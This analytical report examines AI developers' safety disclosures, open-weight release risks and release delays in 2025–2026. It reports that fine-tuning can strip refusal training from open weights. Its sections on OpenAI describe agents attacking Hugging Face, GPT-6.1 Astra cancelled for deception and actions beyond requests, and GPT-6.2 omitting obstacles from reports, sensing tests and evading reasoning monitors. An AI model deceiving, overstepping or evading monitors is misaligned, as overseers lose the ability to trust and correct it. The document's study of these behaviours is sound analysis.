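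Cohere is a more typical business supplier, but much less is known about it. It tells customers clearly which model version they are using and when it will retire a model, and it published an extensive safety analysis of its Command A model. But it restricts outside testing and declined to take part in the Transparency Index, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. This combination makes sense for a firm that documents what buyers ask for, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether Cohere keeps its safety promises. The absence of public accusations is poor evidence that it does.

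### What private documents can replace

A supplier may give customers documents that it never publishes, such as test results, security reports or contractual promises to announce changes. These can serve a customer better than a public system card. A hospital can ask how a model performs on records like the hospital's own, insist on a fixed version, and seek compensation if the supplier breaks the contract. Private disclosure is also safer for details that could help an attacker.

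But customers ask about risks to themselves. A bank has strong reasons to check a model's accuracy and its handling of personal data, but much weaker reasons to check whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen. The people harmed by such misuse would have no contract with the supplier, and they depend on researchers, journalists and regulators, who can't compare suppliers if each customer holds a separate confidential file.

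The White House commitments call for public reports, so a developer that shows its safety tests for a covered release only to paying customers has not met them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed the public documents of 13 organisations, warns that disclosure is increasingly happening in private. It finds that the public now has more information about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

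IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from their customers about how, and how much, people use their models. If a customer's chatbot starts giving dangerous advice, the supplier may hear about it only if the customer reports it.

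## Open-weight releases: one release that cannot be recalled

A developer that supplies businesses through an API can withdraw a model when a customer reports a serious fault. Publishing the model's weights gives up this option, because anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and train it further.

| After release | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
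| Watching for misuse | The developer can search conversations | The developer cannot see how people use the model |
| Fixing a weakness | One update reaches every user | The developer can publish a better version, but the old copies remain |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer switches it off | Existing copies keep working |
| Silent updates | Possible | Impossible, because the user holds the files |
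| Outside testing | Testers need access and must accept the developer's terms | Anyone with suitable hardware can test the model |

Developers of hosted chatbots risk breaking a safety commitment with every update, while developers of open-weight models face that risk mostly on the day of release. Open-weight releases should therefore involve fewer lapses per model, but each one is harder to repair. When Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, it could still have restricted the model if unfinished tests had revealed a danger. An open-weight developer in that position could only have warned people who had already downloaded the model.

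Open weights make some lapses easier to detect. A tester can record a hash of the files and test exactly that version, without an account that the developer could close. Outsiders could therefore discover that a model lacks a promised safeguard or performs far worse than its model card reports, which is very difficult with a hosted model. Misuse is harder to detect, because it happens on other people's machines.

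### What others could turn the model into

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. On their own servers, they also run filters, monitor conversations and close accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that remains, and other people can undo it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained an open OpenAI model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

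A developer that tests only the version it releases therefore learns only how the unmodified model behaves. Wallace and colleagues consider this the key flaw in the safety tests for earlier open models, which measured how often the model refused. People with harmless aims can also change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston, the policy adviser who criticised Google's late model card, warned that versions tailored to coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

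Before an open release, testers have to estimate how dangerous the model could become after someone removes its refusals and trains it further in a harmful field. Their estimate depends on how much money, skill and data they assume that person has. It can also go out of date, because training methods improve while the weights stay available. But an attacker a few years later would probably start from a newer and better open model, so an old release adds less to the overall danger over time.

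### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI promised to release an open-weight language model in summer 2025, its first since GPT-2. On 11 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". A month later, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his reason, that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, who similarly said that this model "can't be deprecated".

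OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about three weeks after the July release it had planned. Only the second postponement is evidence that OpenAI delayed the models for safety, and outsiders can't tell whether they would otherwise have been ready in July.

OpenAI created two worst-case versions of the larger gpt-oss model, which it kept private, to test whether either would reach the "High" level in its safety framework. It removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and the other in hacking. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology, but it hosted that product and could put filters and monitoring around it. It would have had no such protection for gpt-oss.

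OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the biology version answered written questions well but was worse than experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. On professional-level hacking challenges, the cybersecurity version scored three percentage points below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was also below High. None of the models tested could complete a simulated network attack, even with hints.

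OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in the training data, a safeguard that users can't simply switch off. This had little visible effect, as Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without the same reduction. The main protection was therefore that gpt-oss was not capable enough to be extremely dangerous.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, found that the worst-case version generally did better than DeepSeek's R1. During the testing, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI concluded that these were at a similar level to gpt-oss. OpenAI gave harmful training to its own model but not to its rivals' models, which made the comparison stricter on gpt-oss.

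A comparison with existing models is still a weak standard over time. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best open model so far, each release raises the level the next can reach, and nobody can recall the earlier ones. OpenAI also required gpt-oss to stay below the High capability threshold, so it did not rely on the comparison alone.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent. It published its reasons for declining the other three urgent ones. For example, it refused to drop one biology test from its criteria because the test measured something the others missed.

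METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, but the table in METR (2025) adds up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent points.

The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights at all. METR began with an early draft of the method and results for o4-mini. A non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and the draft, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

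METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI placed gpt-oss below the High threshold, but they can't check where that threshold was. This is a serious gap for an open release, because OpenAI could not correct a wrong judgement later.

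The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and people who might accidentally make the model more dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights. Despite these gaps, gpt-oss does not look like a lapse. OpenAI ran the tests it said an open release should have, and it published the results along with the criticisms it had rejected.

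### The Llama 4 card

Meta released Llama 4 four months before gpt-oss and published much less about its safety than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Kahn and Nolan wrote that the Llama 4 model card was similar in length and detail to Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that AI safety experts had criticised both.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, reproduces the Llama 4 model card's section on critical risks. Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks, but the section gives no results. For hacking, Meta gave only its conclusion that the models posed no plausible risk of a catastrophe. The section does not mention any test of a maliciously retrained version.

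Stanford CRFM gave Meta credit for listing the risks it considered and publishing risk thresholds, but not for publishing risk results at release, naming outside evaluators or showing that the safeguards worked. The European Open Source AI Index found no technical paper for Llama 4 that might have supplied the missing information.

The Seoul agreement is a better basis for a complaint about Llama 4 than the narrower White House wording that Meta signed. If Llama 4 was close enough to the frontier for the agreement to apply, Meta's silence about outside evaluators was probably a lapse, like Google's silence over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Frequent releases are unlikely to have caused it, because Meta leaves long gaps between its flagship models.

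### Documents for newer open models

Two studies from October 2026 examined documents across families of open models and scored what developers disclose about how they build their models. Neither measured safety testing. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) covered pretraining, the training of the base model. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) covered "ethical sourcing", which includes licences, privacy, wages and emissions.

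| | Islam and Zaman | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 41 model entries from 17 families | 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers |
| Scoring | 24 yes-or-no items | 20 subjects, each scored from 0 to 5 |
| Use of AI | GPT-5.6 drafted the scores, and both authors checked them | Gemma 4 gave the scores, and people checked a sample |
| Main result | 28 gains and 38 losses over 24 comparisons | Disclosure changed with the wording of the card, and only weakly with distance between releases |

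In the first study, a gain is an item that a newer model's documents cover but its predecessor's do not, and a loss is the reverse. Losses only slightly outnumbered gains. Each of the 24 comparisons covered 24 items, and about 7% of the 576 results were losses. If gains and losses were equally likely and independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. Older models also had more time to accumulate documents, because Islam and Zaman scored the documents available at the time of the study, not at each model's release.

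DeepSeek's scores show a clearer trend. Its first three entries scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, has the lowest score. None of the 24 items would show whether DeepSeek tested this model more thoroughly for safety than its predecessors.

The study normally required a technical report, so it probably missed some of the models with the least documentation. Its Llama sequence ends at Llama 3.1, which had a report, and leaves out Llama 4. The scores also have no independent estimate of error, because the second author checked existing scores instead of producing new ones.

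Xu and colleagues measured how much disclosure changed between releases in 28 pairs, each pair from a single model family. After allowing for how similar the two model cards' texts were, the change correlated weakly with the number of releases separating the models (*r* = 0.15, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). It correlated more strongly with text similarity (*r* = −0.45), so disclosure changed less when the developer kept more of the old card's wording. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an unchanged card keeps its scores.

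This finding can't show whether fast developers disclose less, because the study counts the releases between two models but not the time between them. Three releases could take three months or three years. The sample is also too small to exclude a moderate effect. Even if the 28 pairs are treated as independent, which is a generous assumption, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.5.

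The choice of documents to read can matter more than either correlation. From the model cards alone, Xu and colleagues found 14 large declines in disclosure between releases and seven large improvements. When they also read the papers and other documents the cards referred to, they found seven large declines and 16 large improvements. A critic who reads only the model card could easily accuse a developer of omitting something it had published elsewhere.

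The scores are also a poor guide to safety work. When only the model cards were scored, gpt-oss came last of the ten families, although OpenAI had made an unusual effort to test it for dangerous abilities. When linked documents were also counted, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code came last, because the links on its card added nothing to its score. That is evidence of thin documentation on sourcing, but it doesn't show how Moonshot tested the model.

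There is less evidence for Mistral. In an April 2026 entry for Mistral Large 3, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists no technical paper and no datasheet describing the training data. It also describes the model card as mainly about how to run the model, but the entry links to another company's card, so that judgement is unreliable. Mistral Large 4 came out in October 2026 and Amazon's Ergo in December, after both October studies had stopped collecting documents, so neither study covers the documents released with those models.

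### Open release or the firms that choose it

The public documents of developers that publish weights differ widely, which suggests that open release itself does not cause lapses. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, ranked first in the 2025 Transparency Index, while Mistral, which also publishes weights, ranked near the bottom. IBM's business customers may explain part of that difference. OpenAI and Meta released open models four months apart, and OpenAI's safety report was far more detailed than Meta's.

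Open-weight developers also differ in what they have promised. A thin safety report from Meta or Mistral could be a lapse under the Seoul commitments, which both companies signed. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI signed neither the Seoul nor the White House commitments, so a similar report from either company is not a lapse under those agreements.

OpenAI offers the best comparison because it has released both hosted and open models. In 2025 it launched Deep Research weeks before publishing a system card, and it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. That year it also delayed gpt-oss for safety tests and checked what attackers could modify it to do. This suggests that OpenAI was more careful with gpt-oss because it couldn't recall the model after release. But gpt-oss was only one release, and waiting probably cost OpenAI less than it would cost a company that depends on its open models, because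 OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT in the meantime.

There is therefore little evidence that open release makes a lapse more likely. Differences between the firms explain the contrasting records better, although the comparison rests on very few releases. Open release does make timing more important. A promise to publish safety results within a month of release may be tolerable for a hosted model, but for an open one the results would come too late to affect the decision to release the weights, which cannot be reversed.

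## Firms that delayed, restricted or cancelled a release

A developer that hosts its own model can fix it after launch, so it has less reason to delay a release than a developer that publishes weights. OpenAI postponed its open gpt-oss models in July 2025 for extra safety tests. In 2026 it slowed work on hosted models and cancelled one of them. Google and Anthropic released some of their strongest models that year only to selected customers. If a fast schedule causes lapses, a firm could avoid some of them by slowing down, and these cases show how far firms have done so.

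### Telling the reasons apart

A company benefits from attributing a delay to safety, so its own explanation isn't enough to show that safety was the reason. The dates alone don't help much either, because developers may delay a model that fails safety tests or one that performs worse than they hoped.

| Act | What the developer does | Evidence that safety was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for safety | Moves the launch back until it has finished tests or safeguards | A rule written beforehand, a result that triggered it, and work during the delay that dealt with the problem |
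| Delay for performance | Moves the launch back because the model isn't good enough to sell | None; look for weak benchmark scores, unimpressed staff or a stronger replacement |
| Staged release | Gives the model to a vetted group first and widens access later | A named danger, criteria for choosing users, and conditions for letting in more |
| Cancellation | Drops a version it had planned to release | Test results clearly worse than those of the versions it did release |

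Safety and commercial motives can overlap. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is both a danger and a bad product, and a firm might drop it for either reason.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Gemini 3.5 Pro is the clearest example of a release delayed over performance. Google had promised the flagship model for June 2026. In July, the company said that it was testing the model with partners and that its team was already focusing on the next generation, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*. The model "never came out", according to Mills (2026) in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*.

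The reported reasons for the delay are unrelated to safety. Shao pointed to disappointing internal candidates, and Axios reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind had contributed. A firm that delays a release over performance can still get credit for caution it never claimed. Mills suggests that people may judge the lost time less harshly now that rivals' agents have caused so many incidents.

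Google didn't slow down overall, either. It released three new Flash models over the summer while customers waited for the Pro model, so its testers were still busy. They may have had more time to test the Gemini 4 models, but there is no evidence that Google used the delay for that.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next flagship. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at the critical level of OpenAI's safety framework can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws (Fortune, 2026).

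OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped:

- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while staff attacked and strengthened its research systems.
- It put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs gave better evidence that the model would behave.
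- It halted research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one before letting them resume.

Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold on that date. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more isolated systems first.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Before July, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model used tools. It estimates that the new system adds about 20% to the computing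 cost of the activity it covers.

These measures are the best evidence so far that a developer slowed down because of its own safety policy. OpenAI had a rule and a test result that might have triggered it, and the company made a real sacrifice and did work that addressed the danger. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had "always said" it would take action over a model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the slowdown may be the first public case of a frontier developer holding back a model specifically over cyber risk.

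But OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had just lost control of its agents and would have had to secure its research systems under any policy. California's Attorney General opened an investigation the same month, and TechSpot wonders how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced the decision. OpenAI may have acted more out of embarrassment over the breach than because of its framework.

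The delay to Astra's release is hard to measure because OpenAI had announced no launch date and, as TechSpot points out, never said when the slowdown started or when it would end. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement about its cyber capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that meeting the safety standards had taken "some extra time", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, followed before the end of the month, so the pause would barely show in a count of OpenAI's releases.

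### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond people's requests without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

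OpenAI probably gave up something of value by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. Customers pay for that ability in AI agents, but it also makes deception dangerous, because a person who leaves an agent alone for hours depends on its account of what it did.

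Safety was probably the main reason OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain gave safety as the reason, and the behaviour she described is the kind OpenAI had said in August it would look for. OpenAI might also have had commercial reasons, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. It is less clear that a commitment forced the decision. In August OpenAI promised to require "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, but it set no pass mark. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the model failed a fixed test or managers decided at the time that it was too risky.

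The next model's results would help if they were comparable. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, with a section on "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main findings. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

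OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and then released GPT-6.2, which was worse on one measure of honesty than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it replaced. The two decisions could be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse, but the findings that Mowshowitz quotes compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra and not with the cancelled model. The choice of baseline matters because people disagree about how well aligned GPT-6 Astra was. Altman called it the company's "most aligned model ever", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, while Mowshowitz thought it "pretty misaligned".

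The cancellation slowed OpenAI's flagship releases. The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are 75 days apart, compared with a median gap of 49 days between flagships in early 2026. If GPT-6.1 Astra had launched in October as planned, the two gaps would have averaged about 37 days. The pace of OpenAI's lower-tier releases changed little. It published the safety addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, on 26 October.

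### Selected customers first

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released models to small groups before, or instead of, the public. Their usual reason is that a model good at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

| Model | First outside users | Wider access | Public safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Invited customers, by April 2026 | No general release; the public later got Fable models | Full system card |
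| GPT-6 Astra | Business customers with Daybreak access, 3 September | Planned for the following days | 3 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cybersecurity partners, 30 September | 13 October | 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users, 28 October | By 18 November | Not on Google's list of model cards on 23 November |

MacRumors (2026) reports that Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to select companies, including Apple, because the models can exploit flaws as well as find them. The public gets Fable, the same underlying model with different safeguards. This differs from the usual staged release because Anthropic widens access to a more protected version and keeps the other one restricted. Anthropic can also sell Fable without waiting until Mythos is safe for everyone.

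OpenAI put more weight on what GPT-6 Astra would refuse. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6. Thurrott reports that the launch version would help defenders review and patch code but would refuse to write a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as potentially high risk. Daybreak customers got access only a few days early, so these refusals mattered much more than the staged release.

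In July, Google offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built to find and patch software flaws, only to governments and trusted partners, according to *Google is launching three new AI models, including a security tool* (Tolomia, 2026). On 30 September, Google gave Argon first to trusted cybersecurity defenders, took part in the American government's voluntary pre-release process, and said it would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers.

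Google opened general access 13 days later. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that developers, businesses and subscribers could then use the model, and that Google was adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind, its trusted-access programme. The 13 days were less than half of the European code's 20 business days for outside evaluations, though Google may have given evaluators the model earlier. Google's staff had already used Argon for weeks. Google announced the condition in advance and published its long safety report on the day it opened access, so the release can reasonably be considered a short delay for safety. The case would be stronger if Google had said which results could have stopped the wider launch.

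Google released Carbon in the same way, with less documentation. It calls Carbon its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Artificial Analysis noted at launch that only selected users had access, but Google made the model generally available within three weeks.

Anthropic's Fable was interrupted more abruptly in 2026, and the available evidence doesn't establish why. TechRadar called the model "now-banned" in an article about OpenAI from around June. A ban would suggest that somebody outside Anthropic made the decision, in which case it is little evidence of whether the company would restrain itself. That one word isn't enough to establish who made the decision or whether safety was a factor. Fable therefore isn't a clear example of a firm slowing down to keep a promise. Anthropic was selling the line again by the autumn, when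 it released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

### Whether a restricted release lowers the risk

Staged release reduces the danger of strangers misusing a model, because a few hundred vetted companies are much less likely to include a criminal than millions of subscribers. But the protection weakens as the group grows, since each added partner is another account a criminal could steal. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per month of having an account stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a month is then about 18% with 20 partners and about 95% with 300. The 1% is invented and may be too high, but a programme with hundreds of members needs much better account security than one with 20.

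Defenders also get time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, though the benefit depends on how quickly they can make repairs. Project Zero, Google's security research team, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so a lead of 13 days is short. Finding flaws faster also doesn't help much if nobody has time to deal with them. MacRumors reports that Apple limited submissions to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because it was struggling with the number of reports.

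Vetting customers does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. It might even raise that risk, since a security company may give the model access to sensitive systems that ordinary subscribers don't have. The attack on Hugging Face took place during OpenAI's own tests, so vetting customers could not have prevented it.

Releasing a model to a small group first also makes it less clear when the developer must report. The White House commitments apply to significant new *public* releases, so a company can argue that they don't cover a model available only by invitation. The Seoul commitments set no deadline. California's law treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Partners that search their own software for flaws with Argon look like users, and those that tell Google how well the model hacks look like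 evaluators, but many probably do both.

Google's safety report for Argon was 13 days late if the model's release is dated to 30 September, when outsiders could first use it, but on time if it is dated to general access. Partners had Carbon for up to three weeks before its general release, and Google's list still had no card for it 26 days after they received it. By contrast, Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview although only invited customers could use it. A developer can restrict access and still report on time, but the restriction gives a developer that wants to wait a respectable reason to do so.

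Staged release probably lowers the risk of misuse while the restriction lasts, but a few days or weeks is not long. It would be easier to defend if developers published the safety report when the first partner gets the model, because those partners are best able to check the report.

### Clauses that loosen the brake

OpenAI's framework also gives the company grounds to release models faster. A provision added in April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

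The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one firm achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another. This is true only if the two firms' models are about equally capable and equally easy to obtain. OpenAI would judge this itself while competing with the other firm. If several firms adopt the same clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, even though each of the others stays slightly stricter than the firm it is responding to.

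Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed its commitment to pause. Under the old policy, some test results could have forced the company to slow down even if its competitors did not. Holden Karnofsky's account of the resulting pressure points to a weakness in automatic rules, because staff have a reason to doubt a test if one result can cost their company months of sales.

Removing the rule takes away that temptation, so Anthropic's testers may now find it easier to report bad news. It also means the company no longer has to pause when they do. An independent evaluator could have reduced the temptation while leaving the pause requirement in place, although Anthropic would still have had to stop while other developers continued.

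In August 2026, the two companies were in nearly the situation that both changes anticipated. Axios reports that OpenAI stopped some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, and because it had dropped the pause commitment, critics could not call its decision a lapse under the old rule.

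Nick Moës, director of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone. He concluded that a pause has to cover the whole industry, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking governments and companies to set the pace of frontier development together. OpenAI's pause shows that a firm can stop some of its work while its main rival carries on, at least for a few weeks and after a serious incident. Nobody has yet tested whether a firm could do so for a whole release cycle.

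## Separating the number of releases from scrutiny and firm culture

OpenAI delayed one flagship model and cancelled another in 2026 but still released at least six. Journalists and watchdog groups also follow the company closely. A developer that releases two models a year and attracts little attention will have a cleaner public record than OpenAI, even if it is just as likely to break a promise at each release. Comparing developers' conduct therefore requires adjusting the count of known lapses for release volume and scrutiny.

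### A twelvefold gap between equally careful firms

As before, the expected number of releases with a known lapse is *N* × *p* × *d*. Two hypothetical firms are equally careful, each with a 10% chance of a lapse at each release. The fast firm makes 12 covered releases a year and the slow firm makes three. The fast firm's chance of at least one lapse in the year is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²), and the slow firm's is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

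Now suppose that outsiders discover 90% of the fast firm's lapses and 30% of the slow firm's.

| | Fast firm | Slow firm |
|---|---|---|
| Covered releases in a year (*N*) | 12 | 3 |
| Chance of a lapse at each release (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a lapse becomes known (*d*) | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one lapse | 72% | 27% |
| Expected lapses | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected known lapses | 1.08 | 0.09 |

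The fast firm should expect 12 times as many known lapses as the slow one, even though its conduct is no worse, because it makes four times as many releases and outsiders are three times as likely to catch each lapse. After five years, a newspaper reader would have heard of about five lapses at the fast firm and probably none at the slow one.

The calculation of the 72% and 27% assumes that lapses in different releases are independent, which they are not. A company that decides to leave something out of its system cards will leave it out of every card until it changes its mind. The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers covers three OpenAI releases but may concern a single decision. Critics can count that as three lapses or as one, which makes a large difference when the totals are this small.

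### More lapses or a higher rate

If a firm goes from four releases a year to 12 and its chance of a lapse per release stays at 10%, its expected lapses rise from 0.4 to 1.2 a year. This increase is a volume effect, because it comes only from the larger number of releases. If the hurry also doubles the chance of a lapse to 20%, expected lapses rise to 2.4, and the extra 1.2 are a pace effect. News reports would show a rise in both cases. To separate the two effects, researchers have to divide the number of lapses by the number of releases the commitments cover.

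The two effects need different remedies. Giving testers another two weeks with each model may achieve little at a firm with only a volume effect, because the firm still tests each model as well as it did before. The extra time would help much more at a firm with a pace effect.

A higher rate of lapses per release at a faster firm doesn't prove that pace causes lapses, because the small models and updates that such a firm adds are more often borderline cases. Researchers would have to compare firms' flagships and updates separately before attributing the difference to pace.

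### How many releases a comparison needs

Rates based on a few releases are very uncertain. A standard formula gives the number of releases needed in each group to tell two lapse rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, apart:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a difference that does exist. For rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 releases in each group.

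No developer has made nearly this many releases. Keenable's list had only 223 language models from ten developers over more than eight years, and Anthropic would need more than 11 years at its 2026 pace to make 200 releases. With 12 releases in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as lapse rates of 10% and roughly 60%. If only half of all lapses became known, researchers would see rates of 5% and 10% instead of 10% and 20%, and would need even more releases, about 430 in each group.

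A clean record over a few releases is also weak evidence. Anthropic released seven models in 2025 and was involved in none of the six disputed release decisions of 2025 and early 2026. But a firm with a 35% chance of such a dispute at each release would have about a 5% chance of making seven releases without one.

When counts are small, the busier firm can also look worse by chance. Suppose one firm makes 12 releases, another makes three, and two of the 15 releases involve a lapse. If the firms are equally careful, there is a 63% chance that both lapses came from the busier one.

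### Estimating what nobody has found

Nobody knows *d* for AI developers, but evidence on harmful incidents suggests that it varies a lot between firms. Incidents differ from lapses, but the same journalists often uncover both. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with companies' financial filings. The companies that supplied or used the AI systems reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The databases therefore depend on other people, mostly journalists, and they over-represent large English-speaking firms. They link OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent.

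*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A firm could therefore appear to get worse because it improved its monitoring.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how much one disclosure can change a case count. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries covering two cases for 2024, and 12 entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from a few entries that summarise many conversations, one of which is based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. A rival with an equally serious problem would not have added to the count if it had published nothing.

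Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a raw count of incidents mixes the tendency to report them, the scale of use and the frequency of harm, which correspond closely to *d*, *N* and *p*. They recommend estimating exposure and harm separately, and giving no answer when the evidence is too thin.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how likely fraud is to be detected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal in 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, and journalists and investors searched for the next scandal. The paper counts only frauds that began before this scrutiny, so the scrutiny could not have deterred them.

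In an invented example, investigators expose old frauds at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other companies. If both groups had committed fraud at the same rate, ordinary scrutiny finds a third of what close scrutiny finds. Because even close scrutiny misses some frauds, ordinary scrutiny finds at most a third of the total. Using real data, Dyck and colleagues estimated that ordinary scrutiny detects about 33% of corporate frauds (range 24% to 45%).

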